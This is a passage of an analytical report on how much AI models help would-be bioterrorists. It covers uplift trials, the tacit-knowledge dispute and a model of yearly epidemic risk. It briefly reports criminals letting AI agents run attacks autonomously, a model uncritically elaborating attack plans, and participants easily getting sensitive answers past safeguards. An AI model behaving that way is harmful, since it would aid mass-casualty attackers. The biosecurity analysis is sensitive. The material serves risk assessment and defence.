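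Other reports from the autumn of 2026 also describe more crime at lower cost. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) is about a hacker who reportedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50. A study covered in Mousicos's *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (2026) found criminals letting agents carry out attack campaigns autonomously. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes a market in prompts, tools and access that helps criminals expand familiar kinds of fraud. These reports don't establish that many new offenders have arrived. But an agent that does the whole job requires much less of a beginner than a chatbot that writes faulty code, so the forum findings may soon be out of date.

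### When small obstacles matter

The gas and hijacking cases show that many people determined to do harm don't find a way around an obstacle, contrary to a common assumption. In Britain, the total number of suicides fell even though other methods remained available. Passing through a metal detector takes seconds, but it turned an easy boarding into a probable arrest for an armed hijacker. An obstacle that barely inconveniences the public can greatly reduce an offender's chance of success and, in terms of the decision rule, push many people below their break-even chance at once.

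The other two cases show when removing an obstacle has little effect. Vehicle attacks have almost no technical barrier but are still rare, because hardly anyone wants to commit one. For beginners in computer crime, writing code was seldom the *bottleneck*, the step that limits overall success, because they could already copy other people's code. A small change in access has a large effect only if many people want to act and lack of that access is what stops them.

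### How far the comparison carries over to biology

Bioterrorism differs from these other harms most in how long it takes. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that suicidal crises are usually short and that people tend to prefer a particular method, so an obstacle can delay an attempt until the crisis has passed. Many vehicle attacks are also impulsive. A biological attack takes months, which already excludes almost everyone who acts on a passing impulse.

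A tool that shortened the work could bring some of them back. Suppose an angry person has a 30 percent chance of losing interest each month. About 1 in 70 such people would still be working after twelve months, compared with about 1 in 8 after six. Among committed people with a monthly chance of 2 percent, 78 percent would still be working after twelve months and 89 percent after six. Halving the work would therefore mostly add less committed attackers, who may also be less careful. The vehicle cases suggest that the committed planners would still cause most of the harm.

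Millions of people had toxic gas at home, and almost every adult can get hold of a car, so even a slight change in behaviour appears in the statistics. But very few people are likely to be close to attempting a biological attack. If a country expects one serious attempt every 50 years, and a tool multiplies the rate by 2.5, it should expect one every 20 years. That would be a serious change, but two decades could easily pass before anyone noticed it. With so few people involved, the result also depends on particular individuals' circumstances, which an average from another field can't capture.

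Both differences suggest a smaller effect on bioterrorism, as does the remaining need for materials and hands-on skill. Three other differences could make the effect larger.

First, biology has no equivalent of the ready-made scripts available to hackers. AI added little for beginners in computer crime partly because they already had these scripts, which worked better. The poor results of novice hackers are therefore weak evidence that novices in biology would gain little from AI.

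Imitation could also matter more for bioterrorism than it did for hijacking. Successful hijackings inspired others within weeks, and a successful biological attack would attract far more attention. But imitators would probably take longer to follow, which would give the authorities time to tighten controls.

Displacement to other methods may also offer less protection. A hijacker who wanted publicity or hostages could get them by kidnapping someone. Someone who wants to kill millions has few other methods, so if a biological attack became feasible, he would be less likely to settle for something else.

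An analyst can fairly use hijacking research to infer the direction of the effect for bioterrorism, and can follow its practice of counting attempts, successes and displaced attacks separately. Inferring the size of the effect is much riskier. On the central estimate, undoing the 1973 measures would multiply terrorist hijackings by about 1.9, close to the doubling in Righetti's scenario with strong AI assistance. That similarity does little to support his figure, because the margin of error runs from a slight fall to a fourfold rise, and hijacking a plane never took months of laboratory work.

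Vehicle attacks provide a better check on the starting rate. The 85 American attacks since 2013 amount to about 0.02 per million people per year. Righetti's rate for science and engineering graduates without AI assistance is 0.03, which implies that they attempt one of the hardest forms of mass violence at a slightly higher rate than Americans carry out one of the easiest. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because his includes abandoned attempts and the vehicle count covers almost only completed attacks. Even so, the comparison suggests that his starting rate is more likely too high than too low.

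## Reading trials that measure uplift

Hijackings and computer crime are only indirect evidence of how AI affects someone attempting laboratory biology. Uplift trials measure this more directly by giving people a task, letting some of them use AI models, and comparing the results. They supply most of the quantitative evidence in the debate about AI and bioterrorism. In terms of the decision rule, they measure a person's actual chance of success rather than the chance he believes he has.

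### What a trial needs

A trial needs to define its population, because "novice" can mean different people. One trial accepted anyone with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, which let in many biology students. Another included people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. A third required at least one college biology course but excluded anyone with a biology degree. A result for one group may not hold for the others.

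The baseline matters just as much. Suppose 5 percent of novices can do a task with the internet alone, 10 percent with last year's free model, and 11 percent with a new model. The new model more than doubles the success rate compared with the internet alone, but raises it by only a tenth compared with last year's model. The first comparison measures how far AI as a whole has changed what people can do. The second is closer to measuring the new model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what already exists. A developer could make the same model look alarming or harmless by reporting only one of these comparisons.

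Researchers must also choose whether participants will answer questions, write a plan or work at a laboratory bench. Questions are the easiest to set and mark, but only bench work tests whether people can act on the advice. Researchers should fix the scoring rule before the results come in, so that they can't pick whichever measure gives the answer they hoped for. Graders shouldn't know which participants had access to the model.

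How many participants a trial needs depends on how common success is. In a group of 80, a large improvement will be easy to see if half succeed, but if only one in 20 succeeds, the result will depend on about four people.

### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran what it called the largest and longest trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe how 153 people worked for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. A random draw gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. (One of the trial's senior authors was Righetti, whose estimates of attempt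 rates appear above.)

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of the stock and a set of goals, but no training in techniques and no help from other people. The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks represent the laboratory side of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent).

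| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models clearly did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but the trial can't show that they made no difference. If two more people in the model group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8 percent, and the models would have seemed to help. Given the margin of error on the main result, the model group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

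The researchers had expected much higher success rates, 18.8 percent with the internet and 40.4 percent with models. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That doubling would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a very important change that the trial would probably have missed. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 300 people or more in each group.

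After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times (range 0.69 to 2.35). Both ranges include no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI, but they make a very large average effect unlikely, at least for these people and models.

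The evidence that the models helped is more convincing for the smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. This suggests that the models helped people start and make progress, and that eight weeks was too short for most of them to finish. With more time, more of them might have finished, though some could also have got stuck at later steps.

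The few who finished seem to have been unusually able. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 2 percent of the internet group would have managed both. Three times as many did, so the same people tended to succeed at both tasks. An average over all 153 participants could therefore hide a larger effect on the handful most likely to succeed, and those are the people who would matter in a real attempt.

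The result surprised most of the specialists who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was a success rate of 12 percent with the internet and 27 percent with models. Virologists were the furthest off, with forecasts of 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events of all kinds, came closest with 8 and 16 percent. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, which is a reason to be careful with expert guesses about novices.

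### Bad advice and unskilled hands

One explanation was that novices lacked practical skill and no chatbot could supply it. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, examined this explanation for the DNA task, the only one of the five on which the model group did worse. For their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

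Before starting bench work on this task, participants had to choose suitable materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong items, and some then used those. According to the notebooks, only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 percent, whereas the original count of 56 implied a success rate of 21 percent at the bench.

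The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, so many of the failures that looked like clumsiness began with a bad plan. The effect of good advice is harder to estimate. Another 31 people had requested materials but lacked a workable plan. If good advice had given them one and they had also succeeded 41 percent of the time, the model group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, or 32 percent. But people who spotted the right plan despite bad advice were probably more careful than the rest. If the others had succeeded half as often, the group would have had about 18 successes, or 23 percent, not far above the internet group's 18 percent.

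Good advice on this task would also have left the other tasks just as hard. Only 18 percent of the model group produced the harmless virus, so at most 18 percent could have completed all three core tasks, unless time saved on this task helped them with the others. A rate of 18 percent would still have been almost three times the internet group's.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is good evidence that the 2025 trial understates how useful current models' advice would be, but it does not establish how many more novices would succeed. Participants would still have to ask for the advice, recognise that it was good and carry it out, and the reanalysis did not test anyone in a laboratory with a newer model. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues before the reanalysis appeared expected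 7 percent of a model group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low if bad advice caused as many failures as the reanalysis suggests.

### Questions answered at a computer

Models help much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to misuse. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the study together. Novices who could use several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87).

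In the study, ten people without a scientific background worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models, so each served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience typically did one long computing task each, with or without models. The tests were demanding, and participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest. But the written results come from only ten people, some of whom found a few of the questions posted in full online.

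On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so a difference in time may partly explain the result. The result also doesn't mean that the novices had become experts. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes rejected or spoiled a correct answer.

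If users are also the weak point in laboratory trials, people may get more help from the same models as they learn to use them. Software agents that need less guidance could have the same effect. The Active Site trial provides little evidence on this, because its participants had four hours of training in using models and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. On the cell-growing task, though, those who used the models more did no better.

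Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards on the 2025 models they used. The figure describes how hard participants found it to get answers to the questions they happened to ask, so it doesn't test whether the safeguards would stop someone from planning an attack.

### Written plans

Planning trials fall between on-screen tests and laboratory work. Participants write out how they would carry out an attack or make a dangerous agent, and experts judge whether the plan would work. Two null results from 2024 are still often quoted. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a model, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them with biology doctorates, and found small improvements that could have been due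 to chance. Both trials used models from 2023, so their results don't show what current models can do.

Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent planning trial. In it, 527 people with limited training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased Amazon model from the start. The others used only the internet, and about half of them came back on a second day to improve their plans with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

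Gupta and colleagues set a strict standard for material uplift. The model had to improve a score by at least a tenth of its range, with statistical significance, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans, from 139 participants, showed the least uplift of the four kinds. The experts still rated the model's teaching as equal to an expert's in 19 percent of the model-assisted biological plans, so good instruction did not reliably produce a better plan.

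This strict rule reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. A model that greatly helped people start a plan but did little to improve an existing one would not count as providing uplift. Amazon's result is therefore stronger evidence against a large, general improvement in biological planning than against a narrow one. It also covers only one model, which Amazon changed before release to reduce the radiological uplift.

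Anthropic tested more highly trained people before it released Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. It gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's plans were also significantly better than those of the six people who had only the internet.

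None of the plans was complete. The best had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. A plan with four critical failures fails as surely as one with seven unless someone fixes them. A trained biologist at the bench might fix some of them. The trial shows that the model improved experts' written work, but not how often that would lead to success. When the model worked largely on its own, it averaged 4.0 failures, about the same as the biologists who used it.

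In another trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noted that the model sometimes elaborated a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. This fault would be especially likely to mislead an eager but ignorant attacker, who would be least able to tell that his idea was bad.

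### The dispute over tacit knowledge

If practical know-how were the real barrier, one would expect results like these, with a fourfold gain in on-screen tasks and a doubtful 1.4-fold gain in laboratory work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation at George Mason University, made the fullest case for this view in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She studied the American and Soviet programmes as well as smaller ones, including Aum Shinrikyo's. In her account, the knowledge needed to make these weapons is tied to particular people and places and is hard to pass on in writing. Much of it exists only in teams whose members have worked together for years. Money, documents and even recruited scientists are therefore not enough, because bad management or excessive secrecy can stop people from sharing what they know.

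If she is right, a model that explains every step still can't replace years of shared practice. A lone actor would be at a particular disadvantage because he has no team.

SecureBio scientists replied in October 2026 with *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), which draws on their roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common mistakes takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but maintain that the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basic skills.

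They also point out how many people have those skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and around 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, an international contest in engineering biology. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence about someone learning alone, because students usually have teachers, teammates and a working laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar point about the value of other people.

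The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. The researchers expected novices to find growing cells hard because it depends on sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55 percent of the internet group managed it without one, which supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But only about 6 percent of all participants completed the three core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn physical skills better by watching than by reading.

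The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis weakens the case for tacit knowledge on one task, since some failures on that task came from bad advice. It can't settle the dispute, because the trial left out some of what the two sides disagree about. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. They also worked alone by design, so the trial couldn't test how much a team adds.

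The two sides partly have different attackers in mind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes mainly from organised programmes that wanted dependable weapons, sometimes in large quantities. Jia and colleagues are concerned about a person who needs to succeed only once. Neither a state's difficulties nor classroom success is a good measure of the least that such a person would have to learn. The disagreement is about whether the simplest dangerous route needs only basic skills, and publishing the details that could settle this would be irresponsible.

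### Small groups and large ratios

A trial from November 2026 shows how little one can learn from a small group. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of Beam, a model whose weights the company was about to publish. Twenty people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open model. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

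The sixteenfold difference comes almost entirely from one Kimi user, who scored 56. Eight of the ten people in that group and nine of the ten in the other scored zero. Without that one user, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. A company could quote the averages to make its model look safe, or the medians, which were both zero, to show there was no difference.

Reflection AI acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant but concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The design can't support that conclusion, because no group worked with the internet alone. Comparing one model with another provides some evidence about Beam's marginal risk but none about whether both models help. One participant's score of 56 may also be the trial's most important result, because a low average is not very reassuring if one novice in ten can get much further than the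 others.

Small groups have been common in uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading AI companies and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, which had eight to ten people per group. If nobody in a group of ten succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. At that rate, all ten people would fail in about one trial in 20.

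An uplift ratio can mislead without the starting success rate. Suppose one tool raises novices' success from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, and another raises trained students' success from 20 to 30 percent. The first tool gives a fourfold uplift and the second only 1.5-fold, but for every 1,000 people who try, the first adds 3 successes and the second adds 100. Calculating yearly risk from either figure also requires an estimate of how many people would try.

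### Results that arrive late

The models in the Active Site trial were months out of date when the results came out in February 2026. Four new frontier models launched while the trial was under way, according to an essay one of its authors wrote for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, but companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

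Quicker tests on newer models suggest that much has changed. In June 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gave that OpenAI model the highest scores so far on several of SecureBio's biology tests. The same month, Anthropic wrote that, in its view, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if used without its safeguards. Neither test scores nor a company's judgement can replace a trial with people, and the 2025 trial showed that laboratory results can fall far short of what good test scores suggest. But an old null result can't show that a new model is harmless, and it should count for less as it ages.

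The METR essay proposes large laboratory trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each release in between. This schedule would work best where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. It would work badly for a model with published weights, because the company can't take them back if a later trial finds a problem.

Trials with experts can also have too few of them. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, agrees with the company that the model probably could not replace the rare expertise needed for a new kind of weapon, but objects that this conclusion may depend on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, and only three for chemical weapons. One unusually optimistic or sceptical expert could change the result in a group that small.

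### Who takes part

Some critics think researchers are testing the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an online essay about the Active Site trial, argues that experts will gain dangerous abilities before novices do and matter more for the gravest risks. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that people with some university training may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts did gain more than students, though neither gain was statistically significant.

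The number of people in each group also matters. If trained biologists seldom want to attack, as Amodei supposes, a small gain for many novices could add more attackers than a large gain for a few experts. Trials with experts are better for judging how bad an attack could be, while trials with novices are better for judging how many people could carry one out. People with a little training fall between these groups, and a laboratory trial that included enough of them would be especially useful.

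Active Site's trial may overstate or understate what a real attacker could do, because no trial recruits people who want to commit mass murder. Its participants were law-abiding people who received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and 84 percent attended nearly every session. A real attacker would have no pay or stocked laboratory and would have reason to fear arrest, so he might give up sooner. But he might also be far more determined than a paid student, and if he were obsessed, he could work for a year. The trial barred participants from studying at home and ended after 156 hours, roughly the month of full-time work that Righetti treats as the minimum for a serious attempt.

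Between the second and the eighth week, participants who were using the models came to think that the models had helped them less, while those who had only the internet became more convinced that models would have helped them. If would-be attackers judge the tools the same way, those who have never used a model for laboratory work will expect too much of it.

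## Converting uplift into a yearly risk of attack

If a trial found that AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus, the increase in the risk of an epidemic would also depend on how many such graduates there are, how many would try, and how far they would get. Righetti built his 2025 model to convert uplift into a yearly risk of attack. It covers lone actors who set out to start an epidemic, which he defines as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

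### The six factors

The model is a multiplication:

yearly deaths = people × share able × share not stopped × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else. Each group includes only people who could pay for the equipment.

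The group sizes are among the most reliable inputs. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti counts only the last 16 years of graduates, because earlier classes were smaller and some of their skills are out of date, and he assumes that 60 percent could afford the equipment. Multiplying by 3.5 to include the rest of the world gives about 87,000 people. After checking other sources, he settles on 150,000.

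The "share able" is the proportion of people who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if the police left them alone. The evidence for this number is poor. Answers from the forecasters Righetti surveyed implied about 11 percent for the biologists and 1 percent for the science graduates, while an earlier panel of 12 experts had given 55 to 75 percent for highly skilled people and 0 to 5 percent for novices. Righetti chose 20 percent for the biologists and 1 percent for the graduates. These averages allow for people who give up. Of every 100 who put in a month's work, he expects 32 to last three months and 8 to last a year.

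The share not stopped accounts for obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti estimates that a released virus has about a 20 percent chance of starting an epidemic. He bases this on three rough guesses, but their product is 16 percent, and experts are split into two camps over one of them. He assumes 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, based on past natural epidemics.

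His main AI scenario assumes two test results. In one, a trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus within three months. In the other, AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9. The scenario leaves out any new safeguards.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
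| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able, before and after AI | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Share not stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people per year, before and after AI | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |

Righetti keeps the share of attackers who are not stopped the same, even though AI would help with planning. He reasons that AI would bring less capable people through the laboratory stage, and that these people would be worse at everything else. He assumes that better planning would roughly make up for this.

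### The arithmetic

Without AI, 150,000 biologists × 0.20 × 0.67 gives 20,100 who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, they would release a virus 0.0060 times a year. The same steps give 0.0020 for the science graduates and 0.0007 for the others. The total is 0.0087 releases a year, and a fifth of these would start an epidemic, so the yearly risk is about 0.17 percent, or one epidemic in nearly 600 years. With AI, the yearly risk is about 1.4 percent, or one epidemic in just over 70 years.

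Righetti reports 0.15 percent and 1.05 percent. These are medians from a simulation that drew each input at random from a range 100,000 times, so they may not exactly match the product of the central values.

| Yearly risk of an epidemic | Without AI | AI raises ability only | AI raises ability and willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 0.04% | 0.44% | 0.87% |
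| Others | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.26% |
| Total | 0.17% | 0.81% | 1.38% |

The middle column is this report's own calculation from Righetti's inputs, as he does not publish this split. It keeps the attempt rates at their starting values while ability rises. Greater ability multiplies the risk by about 4.7, and greater willingness multiplies it by a further 1.7. The factor of 1.7 depends on Righetti's assumption that attempt rates double in the two less trained groups, for which he has no data.

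The split also depends on the order of the steps. If willingness rises first, it multiplies the risk by only 1.3, because the people who become more willing are still mostly unable, and the later rise in ability multiplies it by 6.1. (The general reason why multiplied steps behave like this belongs to the question of step changes.)

AI also changes which group poses the most risk. The biologists' share of the risk falls from about 70 percent without AI to 18 percent with it, while the science graduates' share rises from 23 to 63 percent.

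One row of Righetti's summary table is mislabelled. He describes the 67, 33 and 33 percent as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but he uses them as the share who succeed, and a more detailed table labels the equivalent figures as success rates. Taken literally, the label would make biologists the easiest to stop. It would hardly change the risk without AI, but it would raise the risk with AI to 2.4 percent. His value for the two less trained groups also varies, from 26 percent in the detailed tables to 50 percent in the text. Those values would put the risk with AI at 1.1 and 2.0 percent respectively.

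Multiplying the central values gives about 4,300 deaths a year without AI and 34,000 with it, while Righetti reports 2,000 and 14,000. His figures are again medians, which are much lower than averages when a few simulated epidemics kill far more people than the rest. If his results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve he uses for many of his inputs, the averages are about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 and 58,000. Expected deaths are an average, so on his own assumptions his headline figures understate them. This matters for any safety threshold that a company states in deaths or dollars.

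### How many people would try

The attempt rate is the weakest input, and Righetti expects it to stay that way. He tried to estimate it from known plots, other kinds of violence, extreme beliefs and a survey.

| Method | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Known plots | about 0.01 |
| Plots against US presidents | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 |
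| Survey, for science graduates | 0.01 to 100 |
| Value chosen for science graduates | 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3 |

A database of unconventional terrorism lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which someone pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. Among those whose education was known, at least half had a degree. Six or seven cases in 30 years among about 21 million science graduates is a rate of 0.01 per million per year. But few of these people clearly wanted an epidemic. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the case histories and, counting doubtful cases as fractions, found about two and a half in which a graduate might have chosen a contagious disease. That gives about 0.002 per million per year. Righetti still uses roughly 0.01, arguing that undocumented plots offset the known plotters who would not have wanted an epidemic.

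He compares epidemic terrorism with other violence, including the 32 known plots to kill an American president since the Second World War. He considers it about as common as those plots, and at least ten times rarer than mass shootings or serial killing. In the appendix, he spreads the 32 plots over an average of 175 million adults and gets one plot per 400 million people per year, or 0.0025 per million. The main text instead gives "32 per 400M people-years", which is close to 0.1 per million. That seems to count the 32 plots twice and makes the rate more than thirty times too high.

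The third method starts with ideologies that might justify killing most of humanity. Righetti estimates that about 330,000 Americans hold such beliefs and 27,000 hold them in an extreme form. He then applies the rates at which jihadists, far-right extremists and radical environmentalists act on their beliefs, and guesses that 10 to 50 percent of the resulting attacks would involve an epidemic. His middle estimate is one attempt every ten years in the United States, or 0.0005 per million. He judged the size of each movement partly from membership of online forums, where many people are joking. The method also leaves out anyone without an ideology, so he treats the result as a lower limit.

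He treats the survey as an upper limit. Two respondents' answers implied that one person in a thousand would try in a given year, and he suspects some people misread the question.

These results differ by orders of magnitude because they measure different things. A database counts only discovered plots, and the belief method counts only ideologues. Survey respondents have to distinguish one chance in a million from one in a hundred million, which hardly anyone can do. Even the count of known plots is doubtful. Public records show about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti they believed more than ten people a year intend to use ricin.

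The appendix ends with a best guess of one attempt per billion people per year, or 0.001 per million, which is thirty times lower than the 0.03 in the main model. If every group's attempt rate were thirty times lower, the yearly risk of an epidemic would be about 0.006 percent without AI (one in about 17,000 years) and 0.05 percent with it (one in about 2,200 years). AI would still increase the risk eightfold, because the attempt rate cancels out of the ratio, but many people would regard a risk of 0.05 percent quite differently from the main model's 1.4 percent.

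The main rates also look too high when compared with known cases. If they apply to everyone in each group, they imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, 2 of them by people with no science degree. That makes about 80 attempts over 31 years, compared with 13 known cases. One of Righetti's reviewers thought it extremely unlikely that anyone without scientific training would make a meaningful attempt. Both figures could still be right, because a person who works alone for six weeks and gives up might well escape notice. Righetti may also have meant his rates to apply only to people who could succeed, which would reduce the total.

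How much AI multiplies the risk also depends on how often each group attempts an attack. If biologists tried only as often as science graduates, at 0.03 per million, the risk would start at 0.06 percent instead of 0.17, and AI would multiply it by about 18 instead of 8. Righetti's reviewers disagreed about which group is more willing. Four thought technical education makes people less likely to become radicals, and two argued the reverse.

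### Attempts that depend on the chance of success

Someone who expects to need a year and have a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects to need three months and have a 20 percent chance. Righetti gives this example and suggests that future work should formally connect the attempt rate to the share of people able to succeed. His current model doesn't connect them, so the biologists' attempt rate stays the same even though their chance of making a virus doubles.

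The missing connection between people's chances of success and how many attempt an attack could change the result more than most of the other inputs. If people ignore their chances, the risk with AI is 0.8 percent a year. With his doubling of attempts, it is 1.4 percent. If attempts rose in proportion to the share of people able to carry out an attack, they would increase elevenfold for science graduates, twofold for biologists and tenfold for the others, and the risk would be 6.6 percent.

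The increase need not be strictly proportional. Under the decision rule, it could be zero or far more than elevenfold, depending on how many people are just below their break-even point. Estimating the increase would require data on how people with violent intentions choose among methods. The closest evidence, from hijackings, is too imprecise for this purpose.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

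The shift from biologists to less trained people also appears in a simpler model. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson asked whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few with many. They modeled the path from intention to attack as a chain of steps, all of which an attacker must pass. The chance of passing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

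Suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 30 percent chance of passing any step of an attack, and one strong actor has a 90 percent chance. If an attack takes eight steps, the expected number of successes is 0.07 for all the weak actors together and 0.43 for the strong one. If it takes four, the expected numbers are about 8 and 0.66. The weak actors' combined total is lower than the strong actor's at seven steps and higher at six.

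Sandberg and Nelson reach the same general result. If an attack takes many steps, the attacker is likely to be powerful, but as steps disappear, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source. An AI that removes steps or makes them trivial would have this effect.

Sandberg and Nelson's result depends on the steps being about equally hard. Montague (2023) notes that they said a single much harder step might overturn their conclusion about who is most dangerous. If weak actors had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing one of the four steps in the example, their expected successes would fall from 8 to 0.003, and the strong actor would again be the main threat. So the dispute over tacit knowledge is also about who the likely attacker is. If hands-on skill is still a very hard step, AI's help with the other steps changes little for weak actors.

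The online essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that large numbers of people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. The first claim may be right, but the attempt-rate estimates offer little support for the second unless "large numbers" means a few people a year worldwide, which could still be enough for a disaster.

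### What other forecasters expect

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

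The experts also thought that safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, their median estimate was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders.

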